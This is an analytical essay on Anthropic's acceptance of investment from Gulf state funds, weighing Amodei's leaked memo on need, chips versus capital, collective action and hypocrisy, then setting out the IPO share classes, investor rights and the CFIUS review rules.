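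4. The investment will enrich dictators, which is a real downside, but "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is too difficult a principle to run a business on.

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should see how much it could raise without granting the investors anything else, and "hold firm" if they asked for more.

The quotations about need and about rivals appear in Kurko (2025), *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. The passage on military dominance appears in The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans. The phrase about enriching dictators comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

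Amodei's argument depends mostly on his claims about need and hardware. He admitted that the investment had a downside, so he had to show that a benefit outweighed it. He also had to show that selling shares was much less harmful than selling chips, because otherwise the benefit would have had to be enormous.

### Did Anthropic need Gulf money?

In July 2025 the claim of need looked reasonable. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in its Series E in March, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. Amazon had invested $8 billion by then and Google more than $3 billion. Annualised revenue, which projects current revenue over a full year, had grown from $1 billion in December 2024 to $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI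 to Wall Street*.

Costs were growing too. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its operating loss for those six months was $2.1 billion. At that rate, the Series E would have lasted ten months.

Much larger bills were coming. Anthropic had projected in March that training a single frontier model would take five gigawatts of power by 2027, enough for about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the price of $23,500 that Anthropic itself gave for an H100, those chips would cost

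2,500,000 × $23,500 ≈ $59 billion,

without the buildings or the electricity. Developers usually rent chips and pay over several years, so Anthropic did not have to find $59 billion at once. But the chips for one such cluster would have cost about as much as investors thought the whole company was worth.

Anthropic's rivals already had Gulf money. Combs (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* that MGX had invested in OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation, nearly five times Anthropic's. MGX was also backing Stargate, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined President Trump on his tour of the Gulf in May 2025, but nobody from Anthropic did, according to Kurko.

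All this shows that Anthropic needed a lot of money, but not that the money had to come from the Gulf. That would also require Gulf funds to be willing to invest a large amount on terms Anthropic could accept, and other investors to be unwilling to match it at a similar price. Amodei worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things", though he thought it could probably still get many billions.

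Other investors turned out to be very willing to fund Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, the company planned to raise $5 billion in its Series F, then doubled the target because of strong demand. It closed the round at $13 billion in September, six weeks after the memo. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had sought $10 billion for its Series G and that demand had more than doubled the round. Coatue, GIC and Iconiq had each committed over $1 billion, while MGX was expected to put in hundreds of millions. The round closed at $30 billion. If MGX invested less than $1 billion, Anthropic would have raised nearly three times its target without MGX's money.

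By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. It still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Together these equal 93 per cent of the amount raised. That amount includes Gulf money, but if MGX paid at most about $7 billion for new shares and QIA paid the same, Anthropic could have returned all the Gulf money and kept more than $115 billion. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that interest on the company's cash alone was over $1 billion in the first half of 2026, which is more than MGX was expected to invest in the Series G.

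These figures considerably weaken the claim of need, but they don't settle it, because Amodei could not have known them in July 2025. The company did worse in the second half of the year, as we can see by subtracting the first-half figures from the 2025 totals in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

| Half-year | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating loss |
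|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.1 billion |
| July to December 2025 | about $3.4 billion | about $5.0 billion | about $6 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.7 billion |

Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. Without the $13 billion Series F or a replacement, it would have had about $7 billion, little more than its operating loss for the previous six months. So it did need a large round that year. Much of the cash it held in June 2026 came from the $65 billion Series H, which it had announced a month earlier, after revenue had grown much faster than anyone could have counted on when Amodei wrote to his staff.

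Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it holds. Muppidi and Hirsch put its contracts for computing and infrastructure at up to $807 billion. Its cash and investments would cover about 16 per cent of that. Not all of that spending is binding. Starting in 2027, Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. The newsletter thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel.

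These contracts are weaker evidence of need than their size suggests, because Anthropic signed many of them when it already had, or could expect, a great deal of money. With less money, it would have signed smaller ones. More spending by the richest developers also raises the cost of staying at the frontier, so it is always "substantially harder" to stay there with less money. By that standard, no amount of cash could show that Anthropic had enough.

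There is a better argument for wanting one more bidder, which is that competition among investors raises the share price. In the Series G, new investors paid $30 billion for a company worth $380 billion after the round, so they received 7.9 per cent of it. Suppose that turning away Gulf funds had lowered the value of the existing company by a tenth, from $350 billion to $315 billion. That is a generous assumption about a fund that supplied perhaps 3 per cent of the money. Selling $30 billion of shares would then have cost the existing owners

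30 ÷ 345 = 8.7%

of the company. The difference is less than one percentage point of ownership. It would have mattered to founders, employees and earlier investors, but Anthropic would have had the same $30 billion to spend on chips.

The claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money was therefore a sensible forecast in July 2025 but a poor one by September. Anthropic still sought Gulf money after closing a round more than twice as large as it had first planned. Amodei met MGX on a tour of the Middle East in October, soon after the round closed, to discuss further funding, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that cites Bloomberg. The need Amodei described in July can't by itself justify MGX's purchase of shares in 2026.

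### Selling shares and exporting chips

Amodei's distinction between capital and the supply chain holds up well in the simplest case. Owning shares doesn't let an investor run a model, copy its weights or cut off the power to a data centre. A government with a large cluster on its territory can at least cut off the power, and may gain the other two abilities.

The UAE also already had money and needed American licences for chips. When a cap on chips limits a country's AI industry, another shipment of chips helps that industry directly, while another billion dollars of profit helps it very little. On this view, a democracy can sell such a country almost any financial asset without strengthening its AI.

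But that depends on the cap. By the time of the memo, Washington had withdrawn the Diffusion Rule and was discussing 500,000 chips a year for the UAE. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that builders had already broken ground on the first gigawatt of the planned campus. A country with permission to buy chips still needs money to pay for them. One gigawatt is enough for about 500,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $12 billion, and MGX's paper profit on Anthropic reached about $20 billion in November 2026. Abu Dhabi could have paid for the chips without that profit, so the effect on how many it buys is probably tiny. Still, taking Gulf capital is safest when export controls are strict, and Amodei was defending it just after Washington had loosened them.

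Where the profits go also depends on the investor. Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that QIA has a broad portfolio, including a Latin American digital bank and the fitness tracker maker WHOOP. Its profit from Anthropic could end up almost anywhere. MGX, by contrast, concentrates on AI and invests heavily in data centres. According to Combs, it joined BlackRock and others in a $40 billion deal for Aligned Data Centers and is working with Nvidia and French companies on one of Europe's largest AI campuses. Its partner G42 is building the Abu Dhabi cluster. Such a fund is likely to reinvest its profits in the supply chain that Amodei wanted to keep out of authoritarian hands.

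But much of that supply chain is in the United States. MGX plans to invest up to 80 per cent of its portfolio in American projects, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Owning part of an American data centre through MGX doesn't allow Abu Dhabi to send its police into it, and Washington can still regulate who uses the chips. So the risk is mainly in whatever MGX and its partners build at home.

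A government can also gain capability by becoming a customer, without owning shares or chips. Amodei told staff that Anthropic wanted to serve the region commercially, which could improve health and help economic development. He called this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude, according to Tangermann in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s…*.

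Anthropic may already be making sales of this kind to the investors. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) examined public DNS records, which connect website names to numerical addresses, and found that G42 and MGX had configured their servers so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. Companies often add such records when they set up accounts for employees. The records don't show how many people use Claude or what they use it for.

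Domestic repression doesn't require a frontier cluster, so Claude's use policy is a more important safeguard against it than the ban on Gulf data centres. Anthropic can close a customer's account, whereas nobody can easily take back chips that have already reached Abu Dhabi. But the company has to notice the abuse first and be willing to cut off a customer whose owner is also a shareholder.

### The collective-action defence

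Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained a great deal by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He wrote that Anthropic, having failed to stop this collectively, was "stuck with it as an individual company".

The reasoning is familiar from game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to take an objectionable deal. A company that takes it gains *g*. Each deal does harm *h* to something that both companies care about, such as the security of democracies, so both of them count the harm of both deals. Then

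payoff = *g* (if the company takes its deal) − *h* × (number of deals taken).

With *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B refuses | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A takes | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses its deal, A gets 1 by taking its own and 0 by refusing. If B takes its deal, A gets −1 by taking and −2 by refusing. Either way, A is one point better off taking its deal, and the same is true for B. But if both take their deals, each gets −1, while a rule that stopped both would leave each with 0.

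So A can lobby for the rule and take the deal after the lobbying fails, without contradicting itself. It lobbies because it would rather both refused than both took the deal, but it can't bring about that outcome alone. Someone can likewise campaign for higher taxes while paying only what the law requires.

The defence works only for a certain range of harm. With *n* companies, taking the deal pays for each one if *h* is less than *g*, and a common rule is better for all of them if *n* × *h* is more than *g*. Both conditions hold when

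*g* ÷ *n* < *h* < *g*.

If the harm is greater than the gain, *g*, a company should refuse the money even if no other company does. If the harm is less than *g* ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of companies, there is no reason to want a rule against taking the money. A company can consistently take the money and want such a rule only when the harm is between these two values. With two companies and a gain of 3, that range is 1.5 to 3. With five companies it is 0.6 to 3, so the position is easier to hold consistently when there are more companies.

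This establishes only that the position is consistent. Any company in a competitive industry can say that it would behave better if everyone else had to. Whether the gain exceeds the harm still depends on the claims about need and hardware. The calculation also assumes that one company's choice doesn't affect the next company's. If a public refusal by Anthropic had made it more embarrassing for others to accept Gulf money, refusing would have had a benefit that the table leaves out.

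If Anthropic had refused the Gulf funds' money, its rivals might have received more, but probably not much more. Amodei's defenders could reply that the funds would have given the money to someone worse. That is possible, but MGX was backing OpenAI and xAI anyway and evidently had enough for all three. In March 2026, a month after the Series G, it co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to The National.

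A bigger problem with the argument is that the measures that failed concerned chips and data centres, while the decision was about taking Gulf investment. None of Anthropic's public submissions from that spring asked the government to stop AI companies from selling shares to Gulf funds.

Anthropic did hold back alone on data centres. Amodei told staff that it would not build any in the region, even though its rivals were doing so. The payoff table therefore explains a choice that Anthropic declined to make, and Amodei needed another argument for taking Gulf money. He wrote that holding back put Anthropic at a significant disadvantage, so it had to "make up some of that disadvantage while remaining less objectionable".

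The memo's argument is that taking Gulf capital, the less harmful way of gaining from the region, lets Anthropic afford to give up the more harmful one, building clusters there. That position is coherent, and more to Anthropic's credit than copying its rivals. But the argument assumes that taking capital is much less objectionable than building clusters, so it can't be used to establish that difference.

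Anthropic had also shown that it could refuse state capital with no rule in force. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company, citing national security. Kurko and Tangermann both treat the memo as a reversal of that decision, although the reported refusal did not cover the UAE or Qatar.

A more revealing difference is that excluding the Saudis in 2024 cost Anthropic no funding, because the money from that sale went to FTX's estate. In the terms used above, *g* was close to zero, so even a small *h* was reason enough to refuse. In 2025 the money would go to Anthropic itself, and *g* was worth billions. Someone who weighed costs and benefits the same way both times could have made both decisions, so the 2024 refusal is poor evidence that Anthropic would give up funding on principle.

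The reported reason is also a problem for the memo's argument. If executives thought that a small Saudi stake raised national security concerns, they did not believe that a minority stake was harmless no matter who held it. They may have had good reasons to trust Abu Dhabi and Doha more than Riyadh, but the published excerpts do not explain them.

### "No bad person"

Amodei rejected the principle that a business should never benefit a bad person, and he was right that no business could follow it. A company with millions of customers will help some bad people, as will any company whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

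Hardly anyone proposes that broad principle, though. The objection to the Gulf money is that a company should not choose as a partner a government that practises the kind of repression the company says it exists to prevent. A business could follow this much narrower principle. Anthropic decides who may buy its shares in a private funding round, but it does not have that choice once they trade on the Nasdaq. A public company therefore cannot follow the broad principle, but the narrow one was quite practical for Anthropic in 2025.

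The narrower objection has some force for Abu Dhabi. The Intercept cites the US State Department's human rights report for 2024, which describes credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the pursuit of critics abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 out of 100.

The evidence about AI is more specific. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was using the messaging app ToTok for surveillance. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, later linked the app to Sheikh Tahnoon through G42. An anonymous former G42 engineer told *WIRED* that AI had analysed every voice, video and text chat on the app for anything the government found suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. If this single account is accurate, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX,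 oversaw a company that did what Amodei warned about in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Amodei acknowledged the moral problem, calling it "a real downside" and writing that he was "not thrilled about it". But his argument is about whether the benefits outweigh the downsides, and rejecting an impossible principle does not strengthen it. He could instead have said which governments Anthropic would refuse, and why.

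Anthropic clearly would refuse some investors. It is very hard to imagine Amodei selling a Chinese state fund even a stake without control, if American law allowed it. He must therefore believe that something about the owner matters besides its votes. Most likely it is alignment with the United States, since Qatar and the UAE host American forces and China is a rival. That is a respectable basis for a policy, but it differs from Anthropic's public language, which separates democracies from authoritarian governments. Qatar and the UAE are authoritarian governments friendly to the United States.

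### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and the standing to criticise

Amodei expected to be called a hypocrite. He warned staff of a "comms headache" and said the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". The reaction was much as he predicted. Tangermann read the memo as a sign that AI companies were giving up their ethical commitments in a race for funding. The Intercept wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's "double standard" made it as calculating as its competitors.

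These critics conflate several charges that philosophers distinguish. A person is inconsistent if they can't satisfy everything they profess, or if they act against it. A weak-willed dieter who eats cake is inconsistent, but he is a hypocrite only if he also scolds other people for eating it. A hypocrite also loses the standing to criticise. Even if his criticism is true, the person he criticises can reasonably answer that it isn't his place to make it.

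The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). People who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites avoid that scrutiny, and so treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than everyone else's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller define hypocrisy more exactly in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). A hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a norm, and has no good reason for the difference. He thereby loses the right to blame others for breaking that norm, but keeps the right to blame them for breaking other norms.

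Whether Anthropic is being hypocritical therefore depends on which norm its critics have in mind. If it is that AI companies should not build large clusters in authoritarian states, Amodei followed it in the memo and can criticise those who don't. If it is that they should not take money from Gulf governments, the published excerpts are ambiguous, because his complaint about companies "in bed with the Middle East" could cover investment as well as data centres. But he also wrote that he wished Anthropic weren't in this position, and by calling the plan "less objectionable" he admitted that it was still somewhat objectionable. Someone who admits to breaking a norm he applies to himself is not a hypocrite on Fritz and Miller's definition, though he may be making a bad decision.

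The charge is strongest for the broadest norm, that nobody should strengthen authoritarian governments. Anthropic publicly holds others to something like this norm but exempts its own fundraising. Amodei's reason for the exemption was that shares give a state money, while chips give it capability. For Fritz and Miller, a good reason would clear him of the charge. This part of the dispute therefore depends on how well his distinction holds, and it holds better for QIA than for MGX.

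*Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), by 80,000 Hours, defends the company on a related point. The organisation, which gives career advice with a focus on risks from AI, was discussing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. It argued that someone can support a general process and, without hypocrisy, weigh it against the harm it would do in a particular case. That seems correct, and it applies to someone who supports a common rule but has to act without one. The argument is less help to a company that keeps deciding in its own favour. In the Gulf case, Anthropic acted against its own interests by deciding not to build data centres there, but outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

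Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Abu Dhabi stake suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism come from "a cynical policy position" more than from sincere belief. In his view, AI companies present their business as a matter of national security so that Washington will regulate them lightly. The investment is equally consistent with that theory and with a sincere trade-off. Anthropic's lobbying doesn't settle the question either. Its support for chip controls annoyed Nvidia, whose chips it needs, which is some evidence of sincerity. But a company with no plans for Gulf data centres loses little from limits on building them and may gain if those limits slow its rivals.

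Tokson also said he generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China. He can hold both views because the case for export controls depends on facts such as whether Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's and whether G42 can keep Chinese customers out of its data centres, not on the motives or standing of whoever makes it.

Anthropic's public statements about the money are much less candid than the memo. In its statement on the Series G, the company said the investment would pay for frontier research, product development and infrastructure. In a policy paper of May 2026, it argued that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI, without mentioning that one such regime owned part of the company. It declined to comment when The Intercept asked about this. On Wallace's account, that silence is harder to excuse than anything in the leaked excerpts. Amodei examined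 his own conduct in front of his employees, but not in front of the governments and companies that Anthropic criticises.

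## What votes and rights the Gulf investors hold

Amodei told staff that Gulf investment in Anthropic would be "purely financial". Outsiders had little to check this against for more than a year, until the IPO prospectus of October 2026, which Anthropic later revised, set out who can vote on what. The voting rules largely support his claim. The prospectus gives less information about the private agreements investors sign with a company before it goes public, which is where a fund would normally get any rights beyond votes.

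### Five classes of shares

Financial Express and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe the same five classes of common stock. "General votes" here means votes on ordinary shareholder questions, including electing the directors that the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
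|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One vote a share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mostly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
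| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters | No |

Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four founders can settle any ordinary shareholder question. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the voting power of the founders and the Trust does not depend on how much of the company they own, so issuing more Class A stock does not reduce it.

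The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some governance requirements. It used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that handles nominations, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

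Class N shares come closest to the everyday meaning of "purely financial", since their holders share in the profits and have almost no say. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*, Anthropic chose non-voting shares for the placement of about $26 billion that accompanied the IPO, and the reported buyers in that placement were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Broadcom. So Anthropic had a way to sell Gulf funds shares without votes.

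### Which class do the Gulf funds hold?

MGX owns at least some Class A shares. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and The National both report that it bought more stock in the IPO, which sold Class A shares.

There is no direct evidence about the shares that MGX and QIA bought earlier. Class A is likely for both funds, because companies normally convert private investors' preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and accounts of the prospectus describe Class N as mainly for strategic partners. For QIA this is only an inference, because all three purchases that Zawya lists were in private rounds.

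The block of Anthropic shares that Mubadala's subsidiary ATIC agreed to buy from FTX reportedly carried no votes when FTX held it. If MGX's holding includes that block, as the size of its profit suggests, well over half of MGX's shares may have started out as non-voting stock. Nobody has reported whether those shares gained votes in the 2024 sale, at the IPO or not at all.

The prospectus was never likely to show what votes and rights the Gulf investors hold, because US securities rules require a company to name only shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a voting class, and MGX probably has 2 or 3 per cent. Better evidence may arrive in mid-February 2027. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must report each quarter, on Form 13F, what they hold and whether they can vote the shares. QIA and Mubadala have both filed these forms for other investments.

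### How much 2 per cent counts

If an investor holds a fraction *s* of the Class A shares, then

share of general votes = 0.499 × *s*.

A holder of 2 per cent of Class A therefore has 0.998 per cent of general votes. It cannot vote for the directors whom the Trust elects.

MGX may hold a larger share of Class A than of the whole company, because Class N shares carry no votes. Amazon and Google were due to own a combined 28.4 per cent of Anthropic after the offering. If all their shares were Class N, about 9.45 billion of the 13.20 billion shares outstanding would vote. MGX's estimated 227 to 279 million shares would then be 2.4 to 3.0 per cent of Class A, giving it 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of general votes. If every share outstanding were Class A, MGX would have 0.9 to 1.1 per cent of general votes. If the ATIC block has no votes, MGX has 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

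These differences matter little while Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of the votes. Even together, the other voters cannot win or block a simple majority against it, and an investor who bought every Class A share would still be outvoted. MGX may cast more votes than Google, but neither can change the result of an ordinary vote that Founder LLC takes part in.

The founders' holdings show how far Anthropic has separated ownership from control. The revised prospectus lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and unvested stock and, for Dario Amodei, shares he votes on behalf of others. MGX's stake is therefore about as large as a founder's, but each founder also has an equal say in how to use the majority share.

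Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives Class A holders a separate vote on any change to the company's charter that would damage the rights attached to their shares. The Class F share doesn't count in that vote, so an investor with 2 per cent of Class A would have 2 per cent of the vote. The vote helps investors protect those rights, but it doesn't help them choose a chief executive or decide whether Anthropic sells a model to the Pentagon.

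Anthropic said in the prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder and would limit the influence of institutional investors. That protection became more important with the listing, because Anthropic could no longer choose its shareholders.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust cannot vote on most shareholder questions, and the founders have no direct vote on its directors. But thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. That is one reason for the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on special matters. Unusually, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

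Outside investors seem to have no part in this on thezvi's reading, but they did before the IPO. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. A block of 2 per cent can matter more under such a rule than under simple majority voting, because the side that wants a change needs nearly all the votes. If the rule required 85 per cent, for example, shareholders with just over 15 per cent could block a change, and MGX and QIA might have supplied a small part of either side's total. There is no evidence that anyone tried to use this power after the Gulf funds invested.

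The founders' majority share did not yet exist when QIA bought into the Series F or when MGX co-led the Series G, so it can't show that those investments were harmless at the time. In the private rounds, the protection came from the Trust, the small size of the stakes and whatever Anthropic had written into its contracts. Holders of a series of preferred stock often have a collective veto over matters such as a change in the terms of their shares. If MGX invested $900 million in the $30 billion Series G, it held 3 per cent of that series, too little to block anything by itself.

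### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share can expire. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Five of the seven founders would have to leave, and the process would then take about eighteen months.

Class A holders would then have all the general votes, so an investor with 2 per cent of Class A would have 2 per cent of general votes, twice as much as before. More importantly, the founders would lose their built-in majority, and an investor of that size could affect the result of a close vote. Its influence would still be limited, because the Trust would go on electing most of the board, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company from that point. Anthropic's board would also split into three groups of similar size, with staggered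 three-year terms. Companies once widely used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors in one election.

The prospectus also addresses what would happen if someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That requirement is a weak safeguard on its own, and a poor substitute for trustees who can remove directors, because a director can defend many different decisions as a reasonable balance.

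### Rights that carry no vote

An investor with very few votes can still get information the public doesn't have or sit in on board meetings. Private investors usually get these rights by contract, and four kinds matter here.

**Information rights** entitle an investor to regular financial statements, budgets and sometimes meetings with management. Most venture agreements give them to every investor whose stake is above a certain size, and end them when the company goes public. They normally cover finances, but a broad inspection clause can also cover technical matters unless the company excludes them.

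**A board observer** attends meetings and reads the papers but doesn't vote. For an investor who wants to learn about a company's plans, this is almost as useful as being a director. The board can usually ask observers to leave for sensitive discussions.

**Pro rata rights** let an investor buy enough of each new round to keep its percentage. The Series H sold 6.7 per cent of Anthropic, so a shareholder with 2 per cent who bought nothing would have dropped to about 1.87 per cent. Staying at 2 per cent would have cost $1.3 billion. Both Gulf funds invested repeatedly, as investors with this right often do, but investors without it also reinvest when a company wants their money.

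**Side letters** are separate agreements between the company and one investor. They can grant any of the rights above or place restrictions on the investor. A "purely financial" promise could be a side letter clause in which the fund gives up the information and observer rights that other investors receive.

Anthropic has published no such agreement with MGX or QIA. Spark Capital, which invested $75 million in 2023, is the only venture firm known to have a director on Anthropic's board, according to The Business Times. MGX probably invested far more, but such rights depend on how badly the company needs the money when it negotiates, and by 2026 Anthropic had more willing investors than it needed. MGX was also only a co-lead in the Series G, so it was probably not the main negotiator of that round's terms.

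The absence of any mention in the prospectus is good evidence that Gulf investors did not choose any directors, but it reveals little about their other rights. A company going public must disclose any arrangement under which an investor picked a director, and press accounts of the filing mention no director chosen by a Gulf fund. The directors Reuters named include Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, who head the board's safety work, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. But a company must describe its dealings with a shareholder mainly when that shareholder is an insider or owns more than 5 per cent, and it must publish a contract only if the contract is material to the business. A letter giving MGX an observer seat from February 2026 until the IPO, if one existed, could easily remain private.

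Google's case shows how little outsiders may know about such terms. Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, and a contract caps its stake at 15 per cent. Fortune (2026) notes that this became public through court documents rather than an announcement by either company. The *New York Times*, which reported on the documents in 2025, added that Google had no votes, board seat or board observer. Nobody has produced an equivalent document for MGX or QIA. The Intercept judged in June 2026 that the UAE's influence was probably limited because MGX had invested late. This is a sensible guess, but neither Anthropic nor MGX would discuss the terms.

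Listing gave Anthropic less room to grant selected investors special privileges. US securities rules bar a public company from giving important information to selected shareholders who might trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Shareholders also gained some rights that are open to everyone. Delaware law lets any stockholder with a proper purpose ask to inspect certain company records. Stockholders who own at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price, can sue if directors fail to weigh its public purpose. MGX could bring such a case, as could a group of Anthropic's critics who together owned enough stock.

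### Where American law draws the line

The US government drew a similar line between money and power long before Amodei did. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one or order the investor to sell. The committee's rules make three distinctions that bear on the Gulf stakes.

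The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as a merger, a major contract, the appointment of senior managers or the handling of confidential technology. The regulations set no minimum percentage. An investor can get control through a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract. At Anthropic, the founders and the Trust have that power, so an investor with 2 per cent of the stock would need an extraordinarily broad contract to count as controlling the company.

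Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that fall well short of control. These rules apply to businesses that work with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data on Americans. An investment in such a business is reviewable, however small, if it gives a foreign investor any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
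- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or data.

Financial information about the company's performance doesn't count as technical information. A fund with 2 per cent that receives only quarterly accounts may therefore not be subject to review, even though a fund with 0.1 per cent can be if it has an observer at board meetings.

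A stake of 10 per cent or less is also exempt from review as a control transaction if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The investor must not plan to exercise control, must have no purpose other than passive investment and must do nothing inconsistent with that. An investor that fails this test loses the exemption but doesn't automatically have control. The committee then has to examine what powers the investor has.

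The passive test is easy to apply to an ordinary pension fund, but harder to apply to a state investor with business interests in the same industry. MGX builds data centres, and its staff appear to have access to Claude. A shareholder's role can also grow, as it did when Singapore's GIC formed a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management in August 2026 to build data centres. Anthropic has announced nothing like this with MGX. A similar deal would not by itself give MGX control, but it would make it harder to describe the stake as only a passive investment.

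Whether the rules on smaller investments apply also depends on what kind of business Anthropic is. The term "critical technologies" is defined largely by export control lists. The Diffusion Rule had added the weights of the most powerful closed models to those controls, but it was withdrawn before either Gulf fund bought new shares. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Subramanian (2026), in *Anthropic not security threat*, called this the most significant US government intervention in an AI company to date. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026). An order to one company doesn't necessarily make its products critical technologies under the CFIUS rules,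 and these restrictions began after the Series H and ended before the IPO.

Anthropic may qualify more easily through personal data. The rules cover, among other things, identifiable health and financial data that a business collects on more than a million people, and many users tell Claude about their illnesses and debts. An observer seat or access to unpublished research would therefore quite likely have made a Gulf fund's purchase reviewable.

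That gave Anthropic a practical reason to keep its promise. A full review and investigation can take 90 days or more, which is a serious inconvenience in a funding round with several dozen investors. The simplest way to avoid one was to sell the funds shares and nothing else. This makes it more likely that Anthropic did withhold such rights, but it also means the terms would be weak evidence of its principles.

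The law is also stricter about access than about ownership. For part of June 2026, an Emirati employee of MGX would have needed the US government's approval to use Fable 5, while MGX was free to keep its shares in the company that made it. This matches the memo's reasoning quite closely. CFIUS considers whether a foreign state can direct an American company or learn its secrets, but doesn't treat the state's profit as a security risk in itself. President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 went further and welcomed passive investment from everywhere.

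Only investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can get an exemption from the rules on smaller stakes, so investors from the UAE and Qatar cannot. Investors must notify CFIUS in advance in some cases. One is when a fund at least 49 per cent owned by a foreign government acquires 25 per cent or more of the votes in a business with critical technology or sensitive data, but the Gulf stakes are far below that 25 per cent threshold.

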